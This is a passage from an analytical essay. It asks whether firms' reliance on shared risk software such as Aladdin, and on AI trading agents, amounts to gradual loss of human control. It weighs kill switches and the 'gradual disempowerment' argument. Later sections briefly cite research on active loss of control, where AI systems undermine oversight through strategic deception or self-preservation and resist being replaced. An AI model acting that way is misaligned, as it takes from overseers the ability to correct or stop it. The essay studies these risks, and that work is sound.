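The Federal Reserve hired BlackRock Financial Management, the same legal entity that Britain designated in 2026, to run those purchases. Some of the funds BlackRock bought were its own, and it refunded the fees. BlackRock also managed purchases of securities backed by commercial property, though the Federal Reserve handled its far larger purchases of government bonds itself. The choice was understandable, since few firms could have started so quickly. But BlackRock manages its own investments on Aladdin and probably used it for this work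 too. If the model's estimates for company bonds were wrong, the Federal Reserve could have made the same mistake as many of the sellers. An outside buyer steadies a market partly by judging prices differently, so a central bank needs at least one valuation from another source.

Central bank purchases stop forced selling, but investors who have already sold at the bottom keep their losses. The purchases also don't correct a wrong model or lower the leverage that made a fund vulnerable, and they may encourage investors to take the same risks again because they expect the central bank to rescue them. Britain dealt with this better in 2022. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of government bonds over thirteen trading days, told the pension funds' managers when it would stop, and later sold the bonds. In March 2023 its Financial Policy Committee recommended that leveraged pension funds hold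 enough spare assets to survive a rise in bond yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. This recommendation changed how the funds would behave in the next shock, which the purchases alone could not have done.

### A switch for AI trading

In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets will need "guardrails" for AI, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which cut off a program's ability to trade. These would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden raised this as a subject for research and did not propose a rule. She said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly, and that having a person approve everything an AI agent does is unlikely to be realistic.

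Individual firms already have kill switches, which European rules have required for automated trading since 2018. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unwanted orders. Knight took 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. A switch would have limited the damage because the orders came from one program at one firm, and everyone there agreed that they were a mistake.

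Knowing what to switch off is much harder across a whole market. Regulators would have to identify which orders came from AI, and the algorithm codes in today's European reports do not show which firms share a model. They would also have to decide within minutes whether the AI was reacting wrongly to the news or reacting correctly before people did. The AI traders in the earlier market experiments could push prices towards the true value or away from it, and an official watching only the orders would see heavy trading in one direction in both cases.

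Switching off AI agents would remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose every $100 million of net sales lowers an asset's price by 2 per cent. AI agents want to sell $80 million of the asset and buy $90 million, while everyone else wants to sell $120 million and buy $60 million. Net sales are $50 million, so the price falls by 1 per cent. Without the AI agents, net sales would be $60 million and the price would fall by 1.2 per cent. If the agents were selling more than they were buying, switching them off would reduce the fall. In either case, a fund whose agent was switched off after buying shares but before selling the matching futures would be exposed to a fall in the price of those shares.

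A cap on AI trading, which reduced the worst selling in Kohli's simulation, is less drastic. Regulators would still have to identify which orders came from AI, but they would not have to decide whether the AI was right.

Breeden also raised the possibility of giving AI agents public aims, such as financial stability. An agent that held off selling to protect the market would sometimes lose money to rivals that sold, so firms would have little reason to adopt such aims voluntarily. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets to learn which features of AI agents cause herding. These simulations could also test caps and switches before they are needed in real markets.

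Nagaraj and Lee extend their argument about irreversible harm to circuit breakers and other controls that act while AI agents are running. For example, if an unstoppable failure has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9.6 per cent, with or without a circuit breaker.

Most forced selling unfolds over hours or days, so a trading halt or a central bank can interrupt it. Other harms can't be undone, such as an irrevocable payment to the wrong account or the closure of a fund by its lenders. Regulators can reduce those risks only beforehand, by limiting what an AI agent may do without approval or how many firms depend on one model. None of the European, British or American rules for shared suppliers limits how many firms may depend on one model.

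## Whether this amounts to a loss of human control

Each financial firm chose its own supplier of risk software, usually for good reasons, but nobody decided how many firms should depend on one model. Some researchers expect people to lose control to AI in much the same way, through a long series of sensible decisions. Financial firms have relied on shared risk software for about three decades, which is long enough to test parts of that idea.

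### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without the sudden takeover that accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve, and without any AI seeking power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, needs people who are fit to work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need weakens.

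Competition pushes institutions in this direction even if their leaders would rather keep people involved. Suppose half of all investors' money is with managers who have a person review every trade, and each year a tenth of what remains with them moves to cheaper managers who have dropped the review. After ten years, the share under human review falls from 50 to 17 per cent, although no client wanted less human control.

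Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on shaping laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them. The eventual loss of influence could be permanent. CBS News has since covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

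Finance is a small part of the paper. Kulveit and colleagues name trading among the decisions that firms already delegate, and warn that markets might come to move "too quickly for human participants". *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, starts with finance. In its example, a firm's AI trading systems do better than human traders, so its competitors adopt AI too. At first the adopters notice only their success. Later, a company's board might try to overrule its AI and see the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy.

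### Active and passive loss of control

AI researchers usually mean something more dramatic by "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term for cases where AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Its chapter on loss of control covers the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. A footnote excludes the passive kind, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions that their control weakens. In a separate chapter on personal autonomy, the report calls it "highly speculative" that many individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider harm to society.

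There has been little research on passive loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* but did not cover passive loss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by contrast, includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control.

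A risk model cannot hide from its users or resist being switched off, so any loss of control in finance must be passive. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people may keep their formal authority while losing real influence, but they are permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence.

### The case from finance

The critics' fear about shared risk software can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

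1. Many financial firms depend on the same few risk models.
2. These models shape what the firms buy, sell and lend.
3. The firms cannot in practice check the models, overrule them or leave them.
4. No authority oversees the combined effect.
5. Therefore, control has passed from people to the software.

Many firms clearly depend on a few suppliers. It is less clear how many depend on the same models, because clients can adjust a model and rival platforms may use the same one.

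The evidence that models shape decisions is strongest where a rule attaches financial consequences to a model's output. American life insurers were more likely to sell a mortgage security once its modelled loss pushed it into a class with a higher capital charge. The evidence is much weaker where firms treat a risk figure as one opinion among several. Even the losses of August 2007 point more to similar strategies than to shared risk models. Much of the influence of shared models therefore seems to come from limits and capital charges, which people set and could change.

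Whether a firm can check, overrule or stop using a model depends largely on how much time it has. It can't change platforms during a week of market panic, and several of the asset managers in the FCA's 2020 review would have struggled even to check their supplier's work. A large firm can switch over several years, as Amundi did when it moved Pioneer off Aladdin.

Staff may also lose the skill to check a model if they rarely work without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with AI. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Neither study involved risk managers. A financial firm could test its staff with what some researchers call a "reliance drill", for example by having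 them estimate a portfolio's risk without the platform.

The premise about oversight is the best supported. Britain's new powers over BlackRock cover Aladdin's resilience but not the selling a model can cause even when it works as intended.

The premises also have to be true of the same firms. Suppose 70 per cent of firms depend on a shared model, 70 per cent act on its figures and 70 per cent cannot check it or stop using it. All three could be true of as many as 70 per cent of firms or as few as 10 per cent. Banks and hedge funds with large loans face the tightest limits, but they also tend to employ more people who can examine a model in detail. A small pension fund is less able to check a model, but it often doesn't have to sell when its risk figure rises.

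American insurers come closest to meeting the first three premises. The modelled losses on their mortgage securities determine how much capital they need, and they can't choose another model for that purpose. But a public body picks the modeller, sets the economic scenarios and supervises the work, so the premise that nobody oversees the system is false in their case.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Software can only take away control that people once had, and nobody controlled the combined effect of investors' decisions before risk platforms existed, as the crash of 1987 showed. Firms did judge risk for themselves, and officials could step in when many firms went wrong together. The evidence suggests that some firms have given up part of their judgement, but not that officials have lost their ability to intervene.

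### Do people still decide?

BlackRock can fairly reply that people still make the important decisions. Clients agree the mandates, and risk committees set the limits, grant waivers and can abolish limits altogether. People can also take advice without giving up control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, treats deference as harmless in itself but disempowering if, for instance, it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to make value judgements that are not really their own.

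However, the positions a VaR limit allows depend on the model. In the earlier example of two bonds, a new estimate from the supplier let the manager buy $50 million more of bond B, although nobody at the firm had decided to allow it. The risk committee kept its formal authority, but the supplier changed what the committee's limit allowed. A committee can guard against this by adding a ceiling in dollars, which does not depend on a model. Firms that don't add one still have their authority but are using it badly.

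### Has control passed to other people?

Employees of BlackRock and MSCI choose the factors and half-lives in the risk models, and their managers decide what the companies sell and at what price. If these people and the companies' owners now hold the power that clients gave up, then a few people have gained power over many others, and humans have not lost control to software. Such concentration of power is a much older problem, with familiar remedies such as competition law and disclosure.

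*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on an online forum for AI safety research, makes a similar point about AI in general. It criticises Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that the most convincing versions of their story either require misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, or end with a few people holding the power. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

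The critic also finds it hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems truthfully warned them of the danger. The critic guesses that everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

For risk software, the objection is right about who controls the estimates but wrong about who controls their effects. A supplier's staff can raise the estimated risk of bank bonds for hundreds of clients, but they can't know which clients will have to sell, because that also depends on margin terms and each firm's decisions. They may not want anyone to sell. They have influence because they can start a wave of selling, but they don't have control because they can't predict or direct it. Putting more public-spirited people in charge of the supplier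 would not solve this.

Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a related reply about AI in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone had a fully loyal AI representative, they might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. In an arms race, for instance, AI diplomats might compete to make binding threats first and so prevent a settlement. The commenter is unsure about this, and thinks the answer depends on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

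The ten funds with the same VaR limit had this kind of problem, because each fund's rule, though sensible on its own, added to the others' losses. A loyal adviser at each fund would have helped only if the advisers could have agreed which funds should wait to sell.

### Was human judgement any better?

Risk platforms often replaced worse judgement, including Larry Fink's own at First Boston. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents a critic's more general argument that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could give them more effective control over what happens to them by handling complex problems better. If so, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

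A more accurate model can still lead to more missed errors if people become worse at spotting them. In the earlier example of 1,000 risk figures, a skilled manager missed four of the 20 serious errors. Suppose a better model makes only 10 serious errors, but managers have come to trust it and notice only five. They miss the other five, and every firm that uses the model may miss the same ones.

If the managers stayed as alert as before, only two errors would escape and the better model would be a clear improvement. The case for handing over judgement therefore depends on both how accurate the software is and whether firms maintain their staff's skills.

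### Does official intervention settle the matter?

Officials have the legal power to intervene and have used it effectively, so it is hard to argue that nobody is in control. Central banks halted forced selling in 2020 and 2022, and American insurance regulators stopped using credit ratings for mortgage securities after the ratings failed.

These interventions worked partly because a collapse in prices is impossible to miss. A shared credit model that wrongly rejects sound businesses causes no comparable emergency. The authorities' record is therefore much less reassuring about slow errors in where money goes than it is about crashes.

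Even so, the record is strong evidence against a permanent loss of control. Uuk and colleagues describe other researchers' scale for losses of control over AI, which ranks them by severity and by how hard their consequences are to interrupt. A severe loss is "bounded" if its consequences can be interrupted and "strict" if they persist. The failure of mortgage ratings before 2008 did not involve AI, but on this scale it would be bounded at most. The damage was enormous, but governments could contain the crisis and change the rules.

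### Would people notice and push back?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, so society in their account slides towards disaster with little opposition. In Jedlička's view, people interpret what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise, so a trend can stall or reverse. Jedlička borrows the image of technology opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through.

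Such a reaction would change the outcome of the earlier example, in which the share of money with managers who review every trade falls from 50 to 30 per cent over five years. Suppose a scandal at one of the cheaper managers then leads clients to move half the unreviewed money back to managers who review every trade. The share under review would rise to 65 per cent, higher than at the start.

The British monarchy offers some support for each side. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he does not set them, so formal authority can outlast real power. But kings did not lose that power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, lost and was executed in 1649.

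In finance, people have pushed back, though slowly. The Los Angeles County pension fund declined Aladdin's risk tools, and Britain brought BlackRock under direct oversight thirteen years after The Economist's warning. But in the United States, the SEC withdrew its proposed rules on outsourcing. People also need to notice a problem before they can oppose it. Investors notice a crash or a run of poor returns, but they have no comparable sign that a firm's staff can no longer explain its risk figures. Jedlička's criticism is therefore weakest for this kind of loss, which critics of risk platforms fear most.

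The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process would be easier to deal with than a sudden one, because people would understand it better as it unfolded and could use powerful AI to respond. This assumes that responding doesn't get harder in the meantime. With risk platforms it does, because a firm can easily refuse one before signing up but may need years to leave.

Another reader asked online for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Shared risk software can provide some, but only where it resembles the AI systems that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

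### What carries over to AI

Dependence on a shared AI model can build up in the same way as dependence on a risk model. A bank, a hospital and a tax office might each test the same AI model carefully and approve it for good reasons. None of their tests would show how many other organisations had chosen it, or what would happen if it failed in all of them at once. They might not know they shared a model, because each could have bought a different product built on it.

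Leaving an AI supplier could be hard too, though for different reasons. A firm can probably connect its software to another AI model faster than it can move its holdings and compliance rules to a new risk platform. But if the best models make similar mistakes, as one experiment with AI traders suggests they might, switching suppliers would give the firm little independence. The firm may also have dismissed the people who used to do the work. An insurer that adopts Aladdin still has portfolio managers, while one that replaces them with AI agents would have to hire and train new ones before it could take the work back.

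*Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. Risk platforms resemble that earlier stage, because the software does the calculations and people remain responsible for the decisions. These platforms can therefore show how dependence grows while people are still involved, but not what happens when institutions no longer need people. A pension fund on Aladdin still collects contributions from workers and exists to pay them pensions, so the central step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which institutions serve people less because they need people less, has not happened there.

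The successful interventions in finance are also a poor guide to AI that might resist intervention. A risk model has no goals, so it will not try to stop a firm from replacing it. Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence of properties that could make AI systems resist, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for active loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it is already out of date.

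Risk models also rarely make trades on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do: how critical the setting is, what the system has access to and what it has permission to do. A risk platform works in a critical setting and has access to all of a firm's holdings, but someone at the firm normally decides whether to trade. Giving an AI agent permission to trade removes that human decision, and with it the chance to ask for a waiver or a second opinion.

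Experts can read a risk model if the supplier lets them. They can trace a rise in VaR to one factor, and for a portfolio of two stocks they can check the answer by hand. The AXA Rosenberg employee who compared two versions of a risk model traced the strange results to one missing conversion. Someone who compared two versions of a foundation model might find that they traded differently on the same news, but could not find the cause by reading through the models' billions of internal numbers.
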